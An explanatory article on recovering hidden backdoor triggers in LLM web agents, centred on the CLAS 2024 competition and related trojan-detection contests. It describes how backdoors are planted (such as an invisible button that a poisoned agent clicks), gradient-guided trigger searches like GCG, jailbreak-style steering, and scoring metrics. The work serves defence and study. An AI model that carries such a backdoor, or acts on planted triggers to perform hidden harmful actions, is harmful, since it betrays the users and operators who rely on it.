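# Trigger recovery for backdoored web agents in the CLAS 2024 competition

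## What did the agent track ask entrants to find?

The Competition for LLM and Agent Safety (CLAS 2024) was held at NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest annual machine learning conferences. Entrants attacked and inspected large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They also worked on agents, which are LLMs that can run commands, call other software or use a browser. In the agent track, called Backdoor Trigger Recovery for Agents, entrants received harmful actions that an agent would carry out on a hidden cue, and had to work out the cue.

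A *backdoor* is behaviour that somebody plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*, usually a short string of text. The *target* is the output or action that the backdoor produces. *Trigger recovery*, also called trigger inversion or reverse engineering, means working out the trigger from the model, usually with the target already known.

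Trigger recovery matters in practice because people build agents on models they did not train. Someone who downloads a stranger's model cannot see what went into its training, but may be able to guess what harm an attacker would want it to cause. Trigger recovery starts from that guess and looks for an input that causes that harm.

### One step of a web agent

A web agent is a language model connected to a browser. The model receives a written task, such as "find running shoes under $80", and the current page, often as HTML, the code a browser uses to draw the page. It then outputs an action, such as clicking a button or typing into a search box. Software carries out the action and gives the model the updated page, and the process repeats until the task is finished.

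Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, write the loop as

$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\ ta_{<i},\ o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i).$$

The agent receives a user's request $q$. At step $i$ it produces $ta_i$, which consists of a line of written reasoning (the "thought") and an action. It samples $ta_i$ from a probability distribution $\pi_\theta$ that depends on $q$, all earlier thoughts and actions $ta_{<i}$, and all earlier observations $o_{<i}$. The environment $O$, here the web, then returns a new observation $o_i$.

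The formula matters for backdoors because every step takes the whole history as input, so a string that entered the agent's input several pages ago can still affect what it clicks now. It also matters because the model receives text that strangers wrote on a web page along with the user's request.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

To plant a backdoor, an attacker takes records of an agent doing its tasks properly and alters some of them so that the trigger appears and the agent responds with the target action. The attacker then fine-tunes the model, or trains it a little further, on both the clean and altered records. The model learns its normal tasks from the clean records and learns from the altered ones to take the target action when the trigger appears.

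Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *BadAgent*, backdoored agents for Mind2Web, a set of web navigation tasks. Their trigger was an invisible button in a page's HTML, and the target action was to click it. In a real attack, such a button might lead to a phishing page or run code that mines cryptocurrency. They altered half of the training data and fine-tuned three open models of roughly 6 to 13 billion parameters, each with two methods. The six resulting agents clicked the button between 91.4% and 100% of the time when it was present, and never performed the target action on clean pages.

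Testing the agents on normal websites would not have revealed the backdoor either. On clean pages the backdoored agents took the correct steps 69.2% to 92.3% of the time, against 69.2% for the same models without the malicious fine-tuning. All of these scores are multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests a very small test set, so the differences among them are weak evidence. The contrast between pages with the button and pages without it is too large for this to matter.

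*Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) describes a backdoor that responds to a sequence of cues, starting with an initial trigger and continuing with others that the agent meets in its environment. The attack succeeded almost every time and almost never activated by accident, and the backdoored agents handled noisy or distracting pages better than before. Good performance therefore doesn't show that an agent is free of backdoors, so an inspector has to find the input that makes it misbehave.

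### Triggers in the request and triggers in what the agent observes

A chatbot without tools mostly gets its text from the user, so a search for the trigger can concentrate on what a user might type. An agent takes in text from more places, and Yang and colleagues sort backdoors by where the trigger appears.

In a Query-Attack, the trigger is in the user's request. For example, a shopping agent behaves normally until a user asks for sneakers, then adds "Adidas" to its first search and chooses only from Adidas products. In an Observation-Attack, the trigger is instead in something the environment returns. The shopping agent searches normally, but if the results include Adidas products, it picks one without checking whether another product would suit the user better. A request trigger can take effect immediately or at a later step, but an observation trigger cannot affect the agent's first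 action because the agent has to observe something before the backdoor can activate.

Wang and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between active and passive attacks, based on what the attacker can access. An attacker who can type into the deployed agent can use a request trigger, while one with no access to the agent can put the trigger on a website, as with the invisible button, and wait for the agent to visit.

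To recover a request trigger, the inspector looks for a string to add to the user's instructions. An observation trigger is harder to recover because the inspector must also decide where on the page the string goes and whether it is visible text or markup. A backdoor that requires several cues in sequence is harder still, since one string alone may not produce the full behaviour.

Some triggers are hard to describe as a single string. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent's trigger can be a common phrase or a general goal, such as buying sneakers, so ordinary users activate the backdoor without knowing it. Users can ask for sneakers in many ways, and a search might find only one of them. Whether the inspector had then found "the" trigger would be subjective.

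The target can also be hard to notice. In a third form, the Thought-Attack, the agent's final answer stays correct and only the steps it takes to get there change. The example is an agent that always calls one translation tool, chosen by the attacker, and still translates correctly. Someone who checked only final answers would miss the attack, so for agents it makes sense to define the target as an action.

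### The competition

The CLAS organisers, Xiang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), describe the agent track in *CLAS 2024* as reverse engineering triggers to elicit "specific backdoor targets based on malicious agent actions". So entrants knew the harmful action and had to find the input that leads to it.

The fifteen organisers, with Zhen Xiang first on the list and Bo Li last, presented CLAS as the first competition to cover the safety of both language models and agents. They came from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, the University of Chicago, UC Berkeley, the University of Washington and other institutions, and Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce were among the sponsors, according to VIPL (2025), the research group whose team won one of the tracks. There were three:

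- **Jailbreaking Attack.** Entrants tried to get harmful outputs from models with safety guardrails.
- **Backdoor Trigger Recovery for Models** (the models track). Entrants received a code-generation model with many backdoors and had to find the trigger for each given target.
- **Backdoor Trigger Recovery for Agents** (the agent track). Entrants looked for triggers whose targets were malicious agent actions.

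Xiang and colleagues link all three tracks through prompt injection, which means inserting text into a model's input to change its behaviour. A jailbreak needs no backdoor, because the entrant is working against safeguards that the developer built in deliberately. In the two recovery tracks, someone has planted the backdoor beforehand, and the organisers can compare each entry with a known correct answer.

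VIPL says the leaderboard came out on 2 November 2024. *Invited talk* (2024), NeurIPS's programme entry for one of the speakers, lists the conference session on Sunday 15 December. The session ran for three hours in the afternoon, with ten minutes for announcing the winners and fifty for describing the winning methods.

Those fifty minutes of talks would probably answer most questions about the agent track, but the conference's entries for them, NeurIPS's *Opening, Introduction, and Competition Summary* (2024) and NeurIPS's *Description of winning methods* (2024), list a video and no text. Xiang and colleagues do not give the track's base model, the environment or web data the agents worked on, the number of trigger–target pairs, the division into development and test phases, the limit on trigger length, the entrants' access to the model, or the scoring. These details remain unestablished,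 as does whether the triggers belonged in the request or on the page.

### The models track, the nearest documented case

The models track is better documented because researchers later turned it into a test for AI systems that do machine learning research. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the track's task description. The rules below are from the models track. The agent track had the same organisers and year and may have resembled it, but its rules could have differed on any point.

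In the development phase, entrants received a model that the organisers had fine-tuned with five trigger–target pairs, and they knew all five. They could run a search method on a target, look at what came out, and compare it with the right answer. In the test phase the models contained tens of secret pairs, spread over several categories of harmful code. Entrants got the targets and had to predict a trigger for each, of at most 10 tokens. (A token is the unit in which a language model reads text, a word or part of one.)

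With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ different strings of exactly ten tokens, too many to try them all. This is why people use guided searches such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses a model's gradients to decide which tokens of a string to replace.

The triggers were also *universal*, meaning that each one produces the malicious code whatever the user requests. The organisers supplied a starter set of 100 code-generation queries with their correct outputs, so entrants could attach a candidate string to many queries and see how often it produced the malicious code. The organisers also encouraged entrants to add their own data. The rules prohibited trying to access or guess the secret evaluation data.

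For a web agent, universality would mean that the same string produces the same malicious click across many tasks and sites. This is hard to arrange because pages differ. For example, if the target is "click the button labelled Confirm", the search needs pages that have such a button.

Xiang and colleagues describe a code-generation model with *hundreds* of backdoors, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe five in development and tens in testing. The larger number may be a total over several models, or the organisers may have changed the plan after writing their summary, but the documents confirm neither explanation. The difference matters somewhat in practice because a search could find one of the many planted strings in a model with hundreds of backdoors by chance, while someone inspecting a suspicious model in real life might be looking for just one.

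### Recall and REASR

The models track used two scores. *Recall* measures how closely the recovered trigger strings match the planted ones in the answer key. The *reverse-engineering attack success rate*, or REASR, measures how well the recovered triggers produce the target, which requires running the model.

Zhang and colleagues define both scores only in words. An earlier contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, used the same two scores ("trojan" is another word for backdoor). *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), written from the entrants' perspective, gives the formulas used in that contest. Whether CLAS computed its scores the same way is unconfirmed, but the formulas show what such scores involve.

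In the 2023 contest each model contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. Entrants got all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to predict the triggers for the other 80. Recall for a single target was

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \max_{g \in P}\ \text{BLEU}(g, s_j),$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are the planted triggers for that target (so $m$ was 10) and $P$ is the set of predicted ones. For each planted trigger, the scorer finds the prediction most like it and notes the similarity. The average of these similarities is the recall for the target, and the average over all targets is the final figure. Since only the best match counts, poor extra guesses cost nothing, and a contest that scores this way has to limit the number of guesses.

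BLEU is a measure of similarity from machine translation:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\right).$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the prediction's $n$-token sequences that also occur in the planted trigger. $N$ is typically 4, and the weights $w_n$ are usually equal, at $1/N$ each. $BP$ lowers the score of a prediction that is shorter than the planted trigger. BLEU runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match, and it depends on both the tokens and their order.

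REASR in the 2023 contest was

$$\text{REASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}(G_i, T_i),$$

where $N$ is now the number of predictions under test, $T_i$ the target text, and $G_i$ the text that the model generates from the predicted trigger. The scorer took the model's most likely output and cut it to the length of the target. This is a graded score, so a trigger that produces half of the target text earns partial credit. Partial credit makes less sense for a web agent, which either clicks the harmful button or does not. The natural version of REASR for an agent is the share of tasks in which the recovered trigger leads to the target action.

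The 2023 contest ranked entrants by the average of recall and REASR. For the CLAS models track, VIPL calls REASR the core metric and reports the winning margin only in REASR, so recall may have counted for less there.

### An invented example

Suppose a web agent has a backdoor with the five-word trigger "maple ledger quiet orbit seven", where each word counts as one token, and the target action is clicking a button labelled "Delete account". Two entrants, A and B, each submit one string, and a scorer adds each string to 100 different tasks. The strings and results are made up.

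Entrant A submits "velvet orbit submit now please". The agent clicks the button in 95 of the 100 tasks, so REASR is 0.95. Of A's five tokens, only "orbit" occurs in the planted trigger. If recall simply counts shared tokens, it is 1/5, or 0.20. If it is BLEU with sequences of up to four tokens, it is zero, because A's string has no two neighbouring tokens in common with the planted one, and a single $p_n$ of zero brings the whole product down to zero. (Some software adds a small correction to avoid this.)

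Entrant B submits "maple ledger quiet orbit lamp", which gets the first four of the five tokens right. This backdoor depends heavily on the last token, so the agent clicks the button in only 30 tasks. B's recall, the share of the trigger's tokens that it found, is 0.80. For BLEU, the shares of matching sequences of one, two, three and four tokens are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. Their product is 0.2, and the BLEU score is the fourth root of that, about 0.67.

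| | REASR | Recall, shared tokens | Average | Recall, BLEU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.00 | 0.475 |
| Entrant B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.550 | 0.67 | 0.484 |

String A wins if recall counts shared tokens, and string B wins narrowly if recall is measured by BLEU. On REASR alone, A is far ahead. The agent and the two strings are the same in each case, so the ranking depends on the scoring. Because the agent track's scoring is unknown, even a published ranking would be hard to interpret.

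Entrant B's string is close to the one the attacker planted. Entrant A has found an *alternative trigger*, a string that reliably produces the harmful action although nobody trained the agent to respond to it. Maloyan and colleagues report that entrants in the 2023 contest had a far easier time finding strings that produced the target than finding the planted triggers.

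## How can a hidden trigger be searched for, and what did the winners do?

When the target is known, trigger recovery becomes an optimisation problem: find the short string that makes the target most likely across many tasks. One common way to write it is

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal{V}^k}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(t \mid x_i \oplus s).$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ practice tasks, $x_i \oplus s$ is that task with the string $s$ inserted, and $t$ is the target. The model outputs the target with probability $p_\theta$, the vocabulary is $\mathcal{V}$, and the string is $k$ tokens long. Averaging over tasks favours universal triggers, since a string that works on one task and fails on the rest gets a poor score.

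The formula uses probability instead of counting successes because almost every string fails at first and would get a count of zero. Probability still separates a string that gives the target a one-in-a-million chance from one that gives it a one-in-a-billion chance, so the search can move toward better strings.

Trying every string is impractical even for triggers of five tokens, half the length allowed in the models track. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens gives $V^k$ strings of length $k$. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which gives about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ strings of five tokens. Testing them all at a million strings a second would take about a billion years.

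### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Andy Zou and three co-authors published GCG in 2023 as a way to jailbreak chatbots, and people have since adapted it to trigger recovery. It starts from an arbitrary string and changes one token per round:

1. **Compute the gradient.** Let $L$ be the loss, meaning the average above with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. Represent the token at position $j$ as a vector $e_j$ with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The gradient $g_j = \nabla_{e_j} L$ then has one number for each possible replacement.
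2. **Shortlist replacements.** The change in loss from putting token $v$ at position $j$ is roughly $g_{j,v} - g_{j,s_j}$, where $s_j$ is the current token. For each position, keep the tokens with the lowest values, say the best 256.
3. **Test some of them.** Draw a few hundred single-token swaps at random from the shortlists and run the model on each to get its real loss.
4. **Keep the best swap** and start again from the new string.

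The third step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping a token is a large change. The estimates are therefore often wrong, but they are good enough to shortlist swaps. For a ten-token string and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the shortlists reduce about 500,000 possible single swaps to 2,560.

GCG has trouble when a backdoor responds only to its complete trigger. If the search for the invented trigger "maple ledger quiet orbit seven" starts from five unrelated words, putting "quiet" in the right place may not make the target any more likely, in which case the gradient doesn't favor that word. The search is much more likely to succeed if part of the trigger produces part of the effect.

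### When the target is a click

Web agents change the problem in several ways. These follow from how the agents work, not from anything published about the CLAS agent track.

The target text now differs between tasks. An agent might output "click [1482]", where the number identifies a button on the current page, but the same kind of button might be number 77 on another page. The searcher therefore has to find the relevant button on every practice page and write a separate target $t_i$ for each one. It also helps to choose tasks where clicking that button is wrong, because otherwise a string can look successful when the agent would have clicked the button anyway.

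The fixed format makes part of the task easier, because an agent writes "click" and the brackets at many steps with or without a trigger, so those tokens barely affect the search. The main task is to find a trigger that makes the agent choose one element over the others on the page, which may be easier than making a model write twenty lines of malicious code.

The reasoning that an agent writes before it acts makes the search harder, however, because the action depends on it. If $h$ is the reasoning and $a$ the action, then

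$$p(a \mid x \oplus s) = \sum_h p(h \mid x \oplus s)\ p(a \mid x \oplus s,\ h).$$

A searcher can't sum over every possible line of reasoning $h$. They can sample a few, which makes the score noisy, or write one plausible $h$ and search for a string that produces both that reasoning and the click. The second option takes less compute but may miss a backdoor whose training examples contained quite different reasoning.

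Longer pages also increase the computation a search needs. If each round tests 512 strings on 20 tasks, the model reads about a million tokens per round with coding requests of 100 tokens, and about 51 million with web pages of 5,000 tokens. When the string comes after the page, software can process the page once and reuse the result for all 512 candidates, because these models compute each token from the tokens before it. The model has to reread the page for every candidate if the string is in a request that comes before it. The trigger's position could therefore change the amount of computation many times over.

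GCG could still work, since researchers have used it to find strings that, when placed in a page's HTML, hijack a web agent built on Llama 3.1.

### The winning entries

There appears to be no public account of who won the agent track or how. NeurIPS's entry for the talks on winning methods lists no teams, and no leaderboard, winners' paper or code for the track seems to be available. The methods that won the models track don't show what the agent track's winners did.

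The winning team in the models track, Matrix666, came from VIPL, a research group at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The team consisted of the master's student Zhiguang Lu, a doctoral candidate and three professors. According to VIPL, the team combined gradient-guided search, jailbreak attacks and membership inference attacks. VIPL gives no further detail, so the explanation below of why each part could help is inference.

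Gradient-guided search is the most obvious part of the approach, since it makes the enormous space of possible strings manageable. The team may have used GCG or a variant of it.

Jailbreak techniques could help if the code model had some tendency to refuse malicious requests. A string that weakens the refusal makes the target more likely, even if it looks nothing like the planted trigger. Some related evidence comes from a different backdoor contest, held at the machine learning security conference SaTML in 2024. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a team there that found it was enough to influence the first few tokens of a response. Once the model had begun a harmful answer, it was much more likely to continue.

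Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training data, often by checking whether the model assigns it unusually high probability. The planted triggers were in the fine-tuning data, probably many times. If several strings all produce the target, a team could therefore choose the one that seems most likely to have been in that data. This should mostly improve recall, while jailbreak techniques should mostly improve REASR.

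VIPL reports that Matrix666 beat the second-placed team by 12.1% on REASR, which could mean percentage points or a relative difference. If the second team had scored 0.60, for example, the winning score would be 0.721 on the first reading and about 0.673 on the second. VIPL's text doesn't give either team's score or break down what each component contributed.

### Rerunning the models track with AI agents

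Zhang and colleagues provide a second look at how hard the models track was. They gave its task to AI research agents, which had to write a better search program than the GCG program supplied as a baseline. Each agent had up to 50 steps and five hours per attempt. The program could run for at most half an hour on a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory. Zhang and colleagues ran eight attempts for each agent and reported the best, measured as

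$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{baseline}}{\text{top human} - \text{baseline}} \times 100\%.$$

An agent that only matches the baseline gets 0%, and one that matches the best human entry gets 100%.

| Entry | Model version released | Improvement over GCG baseline | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top human entry | – | 621.3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | October 2024 | 247.9% | 39.9% |
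| Gemini-exp-1206 | December 2024 | 80.4% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 64.5% | 10.4% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 38.8% | 6.2% |

The large improvements partly reflect a very weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues describe the output of that baseline, GCG, as essentially random predictions on this task. By their figures, the top human entry scored about 7.2 times as much as the baseline, so if scores cannot go above 1, the baseline scored at most 0.14. By the same reasoning, Claude's program scored at most 0.48.

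The result suggests that unmodified GCG works poorly on a small budget, and that the best human entrants had found a considerably better method. It does not show that GCG is useless for trigger recovery, because the baseline may have had very little time. The hidden test set had tens of targets. If there were 30 and the baseline had the same half-hour limit as the agents' programs, it had one minute per trigger, and GCG tests hundreds of strings per round.

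Claude's program was also slower and more complicated than most, so some of its lead may have come from using more of the time available. Giving the agents ideas didn't clearly help them. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ideas from research papers and top competitors' reports, it closed 8.8% of the gap, compared with 10.4% without them. With ideas from another AI system, it closed 4.0%. Each setting had only eight attempts, so the difference between 8.8% and 10.4% could easily be chance.

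Much stronger models than these had appeared by late 2026. A Stanford database of results on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark lists seven agents, the same number as their paper, so newer models seem to have no public scores. The 39.9% is best read as a measure of what agents could do around the start of 2025.

### Comparing several poisoned models

Rando and colleagues, who organised the SaTML contest, made five chatbots from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each with a different planted trigger. Adding the trigger to a harmful request made the chatbot comply instead of refusing. Entrants received all five models, an advantage an inspector would rarely have, and had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each. A separate model graded how safe each response was, and entrants tried to get the lowest grades possible rather than produce a fixed target text.

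The two best teams began by comparing the models' *embeddings*. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token, 4,096 of them in this case. The teams reasoned that a trigger's tokens appeared abnormally often in the poisoned training data, so training should have moved their embeddings unusually far. For each token $i$, the winning team, TML, measured the distance between its embeddings in two models, $r$ and $q$:

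$$d_i(r,q) = \lVert v_i^{r} - v_i^{q} \rVert_2.$$

A large distance could come from either model's trigger. To find the tokens from model $r$'s trigger, TML compared the model with each of the other four, listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances each time, and kept only the tokens on all four lists. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Sixty-two candidates make about 916 million five-token strings, compared with $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ for the full vocabulary. TML then used random search, replacing one token at a time and keeping the change if the safety grade fell.

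Krystof Mitka, who came second, recovered one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", and another except for its final exclamation mark. For the second trigger, the comparison had picked out only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". The organisers had announced that some triggers were readable English, so Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing.

Summed over the five models, the average safety grade was 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. TML reached −33.4 and Mitka −29.7. The third-placed team, Cod, reached −20.4 without comparing embeddings. It kept its five best strings, recombined them and changed individual tokens, and used GCG to improve the results. Cod could not compute gradients through the safety grader, so it searched for strings that made known harmful responses more likely, which is close to the objective at the start of this section. GCG gave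 Cod its largest improvements, even though it did badly as the baseline for the CLAS task.

The gap between second and third place suggests that access to related models helped a lot, although the teams also differed in other ways. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to have several copies of a model with different backdoors. Someone inspecting a single downloaded agent could try comparing it with the public model it was built from, but harmless fine-tuning also changes embeddings. Some fine-tuning methods train only a small set of added weights and leave the embeddings unchanged, so comparing them would reveal nothing. The signal in the contest was probably also stronger than usual, because the organisers poisoned 25% of the training data, while earlier work found that 5% was enough for a successful attack.

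TML also tried a method that didn't depend on comparing models. Two of the chatbots tended to refuse in nearly the same words, so the team used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely and limited its random search to the best 1,024. On one of the two chatbots, the resulting string lowered the average safety grade to −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the planted trigger, though the two strings had no tokens in common.

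## Does a string that causes the target action reveal a backdoor?

In the invented example above, entrant A's string made a web agent click "Delete account" in 95 of 100 tasks. This shows that the string causes the target action, but not that it is the trigger somebody planted, or even that the agent has a planted backdoor. In CLAS, the organisers had planted the backdoors, but someone inspecting a downloaded agent can't assume it has one.

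An inspector can check whether a string causes the target action by running the agent on new tasks with and without the string. Checking whether it is the planted trigger requires an answer key, the poisoned training data or some other trace of what the attacker did. To check whether the agent has a backdoor at all, the inspector needs to know how easily the same search would succeed on an agent without one.

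### Steering an agent that has no backdoor

Directly instructing a clean agent to delete an account is the easiest way to make it do so. Entrant A's string, "velvet orbit submit now please", contains something close to an instruction, so a clean agent might follow it too.

Meaningless strings can also steer clean models, as GCG's use in jailbreaking shows. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, besides recovering triggers, entrants also had to make safety-trained Llama 2 chatbots misbehave in a separate task. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) point out in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that both tasks amount to finding inputs that lead to a given output, and that GCG is useful for both.

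Ordinary training can also produce cues that look like triggers. The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of putting "Respond Spanish:" before a text, which makes a model answer in Spanish. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) gives an example from face recognition. If a person wears the same unusual glasses in every training photo, the model may mistake other people wearing those glasses for that person. A shopping agent could learn from unpoisoned records that "last chance" usually comes before a click on "Buy now".

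*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) describes detectors that recover a string and use its loss and success rate to predict whether the model has a backdoor. Those numbers mean little without the same measurements from clean models.

### Comparing the suspect with clean agents

The control is to run the same search, with the same practice tasks and computing budget, on clean agents that have the same base model and similar training on browsing tasks. The inspector can then compare how often the best strings work on new tasks, how many rounds the search took to find them, and how short they are.

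Comparing a suspect agent with a clean one requires a separate search on each. Trying a string found on the suspect agent on the clean one isn't enough, because GCG fits a string to one model's weights, and the string may fail on another model even if neither has a backdoor.

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should count. If $B$ means that the agent has a backdoor and $E$ is the result of the search, then

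$$\frac{P(B\mid E)}{P(\text{not } B\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid B)}{P(E\mid \text{not } B)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not } B)}.$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is backdoored. If the search eventually succeeds on 98% of backdoored agents and 90% of clean ones, a success raises that probability only to 10.8%. If the search succeeds within 500 rounds on 80% of backdoored agents but only 5% of clean ones, a success within 500 rounds raises the probability from 10% to 64%.

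One clean agent is too few for comparison, because clean agents also differ from each other. If the suspect were clean and otherwise no different from $n$ clean agents, it would have a $1/(n+1)$ chance of giving the most suspicious result, or one in six with five clean agents and one in twenty with nineteen.

Search effort and string length can mislead too. The organisers of the 2023 challenge trained their final models to resist searches like GCG, and Straznickas and colleagues found it harder to produce the targets in those models than in the earlier ones when starting from random strings. An attacker could do the same, so a slow search doesn't show that an agent has no backdoor. Image scanners treat an exceptionally small trigger as the sign of a backdoor, but the glasses show that unpoisoned data can produce a small one too. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) therefore calls for excluding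 tokens naturally associated with the target. For an agent whose target is "Delete account", those would include "delete" and "remove".

There is good evidence that comparing a suspect model with clean models helps. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used only the weights of a small language model to measure how strongly fine-tuning had changed its response to each token in its vocabulary. Token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw signal had nothing to do with backdoors. Khilar then measured how many standard deviations each token's score was above its average in a handful of clean models. The top-ranked token was part of the planted trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, while the method recovered nothing without the comparison. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it by penalising this signal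 during training, without weakening the backdoor.

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* raises the objection that anyone who has a clean model for the job could use it instead of the suspect. This is a fair point if the clean model is as good as the suspect. But a control can be much worse at the job, and in Khilar's experiments the clean models didn't even need to have learned the same task. Someone could fine-tune a few mediocre web agents for comparison and still want to use the better one they downloaded.

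### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

The 2023 challenge shows how far apart causing the target and finding the planted trigger can be. Maloyan and colleagues report these scores for the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | about 0.14 | – |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
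| GCG, best run | 0.167 | 0.987 |

PEZ, GBDA, UAT and ARCA are other gradient-based searches. The figure for random sentences comes from Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). The thesis lists the best run as one of Maloyan's own competition results. The earlier paper credits that run to the winning team.

The best run produced the target action almost every time, but its recall was only 0.027 higher than that of random sentences. Maloyan and colleagues give 0.14 to 0.17 as the recall for random guessing, and by that measure the best run did no better than chance. Every other search in the table had lower recall than random sentences.

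Random guesses score above zero because BLEU gives credit for shared sequences of words. One planted trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." Suppose an entrant guesses "I spend a chunk of my income on books". If each word is one token, five of the guess's nine words match, as do four of its eight pairs, three of its seven triples and two of its six sequences of four. After a small penalty for being shorter than the trigger, the guess gets a BLEU score of about 0.40, although it has nothing to do with the backdoor. Most guesses match much less, but entrants submitted 20 strings per target and only the best matches counted. The planted triggers were often ordinary sentences, which gave guesses of that kind an advantage over the gibberish that searches tend to produce.

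Straznickas and colleagues, who won the contest for the smaller model, produced all the targets on their own system and scored 97% and 98% on the two leaderboards. They cut the average search time per target from 120 to 17 seconds. They report that no entrant identified the planted triggers.

Their experiment starting GCG from planted triggers helps explain why. In the final model, the search stayed at the planted trigger only about 33% of the time and otherwise moved to a nearby string that made the target more likely. In the development model, it stayed only 5.5% of the time. A search that maximises the target's probability will therefore often leave the planted trigger even if it starts there, and more computing power won't fix that.

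Entrants had the targets, some of the triggers and the original clean model, and an ordinary inspector would probably have none of these. Straznickas and colleagues conclude that recovering planted triggers in practice "seems quite hard", and suspect that detecting tampering is much easier. The contest didn't test whether detection is easier, and their retrospective gives no success rate for the same searches on the original model. The 98% therefore isn't evidence that a successful search distinguishes a backdoored model from a clean one.

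Likewise, Matrix666's lead in REASR in the CLAS models track doesn't show how close the team came to the planted triggers.

### Alternative triggers that use the backdoor

Some alternative triggers work because of the backdoor, while others exploit weaknesses that a clean model would also have. Two studies from 2026 looked for the first kind.

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots whose triggers made them answer harmful requests. They first tested pieces of the planted triggers. In Llama 2, "BadMagic" worked on 70% of 50 requests, "agic" on 52% and "gic" on 32%. In Qwen2.5, another open model, "BadMagic" worked on 50% and "gic" on only 6%. So part of a trigger can activate a backdoor, but how much of it is needed varies.

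They then used a GCG-based search to find three-token strings in five models, each with four kinds of backdoor. Most of the strings were gibberish, such as "DEV grpcCONS". The strings worked on average 65.5% of the time on 712 other harmful requests, compared with 65.2% for the planted triggers. These rates are similar partly because the researchers kept only strings that reached 90% of the planted trigger's success rate during the search.

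These strings could still have been ordinary jailbreaks. A search on clean models would settle this, but Li and colleagues report none. Their repair experiment is some evidence that the strings used the backdoors. They identified the neurons whose activity changed when the found strings were present, about 0.1% of all neurons, and nearly switched them off. The planted triggers' average success rate fell from 65.2% to 2.5%. However, a repair that makes a chatbot better at refusing harmful requests would stop both backdoors and ordinary jailbreaks.

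In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers. They averaged a model's internal features over clean images and over the same images with the planted trigger, and took the difference as the direction in which the backdoor shifts an image's features. They then searched for small pixel changes that shifted the features the same way. After two standard repairs on a ten-class dataset, the planted triggers worked 8% to 21% of the time, where chance is 10%, but new pixel changes still worked 63% to 87% of the time.

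This suggests that a repair can neutralise the planted trigger and leave the backdoor in place. However, the researchers computed the changes separately for each image, and targeted changes of this sort can fool clean classifiers too, so some of the 63% to 87% may have nothing to do with the backdoor. They checked that the planted triggers did nothing to clean models, but didn't report running their search on those models.

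If many strings activate a backdoor, the planted one may behave differently from the rest. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) tested this on the five chatbots from the SaTML contest in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*. They added phrases such as "Reply in English" to each string, or changed its capitals and punctuation, and measured how much the chatbot's safety grade changed. In the first chatbot, adding phrases changed the grade by 7% for the planted trigger and by an average of 136% for entrants' strings.

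Across the five chatbots, a planted trigger scored better than an entrant's string about 90% of the time in the test with added phrases and 84% in the test with small changes. These figures are rough because there were only five planted triggers. On another set of models, whose backdoors produced fixed sentences, Bhasin and colleagues took a large change after an added phrase as a sign of a real trigger, the opposite of their rule here, so someone inspecting an unfamiliar agent wouldn't know which rule to use.

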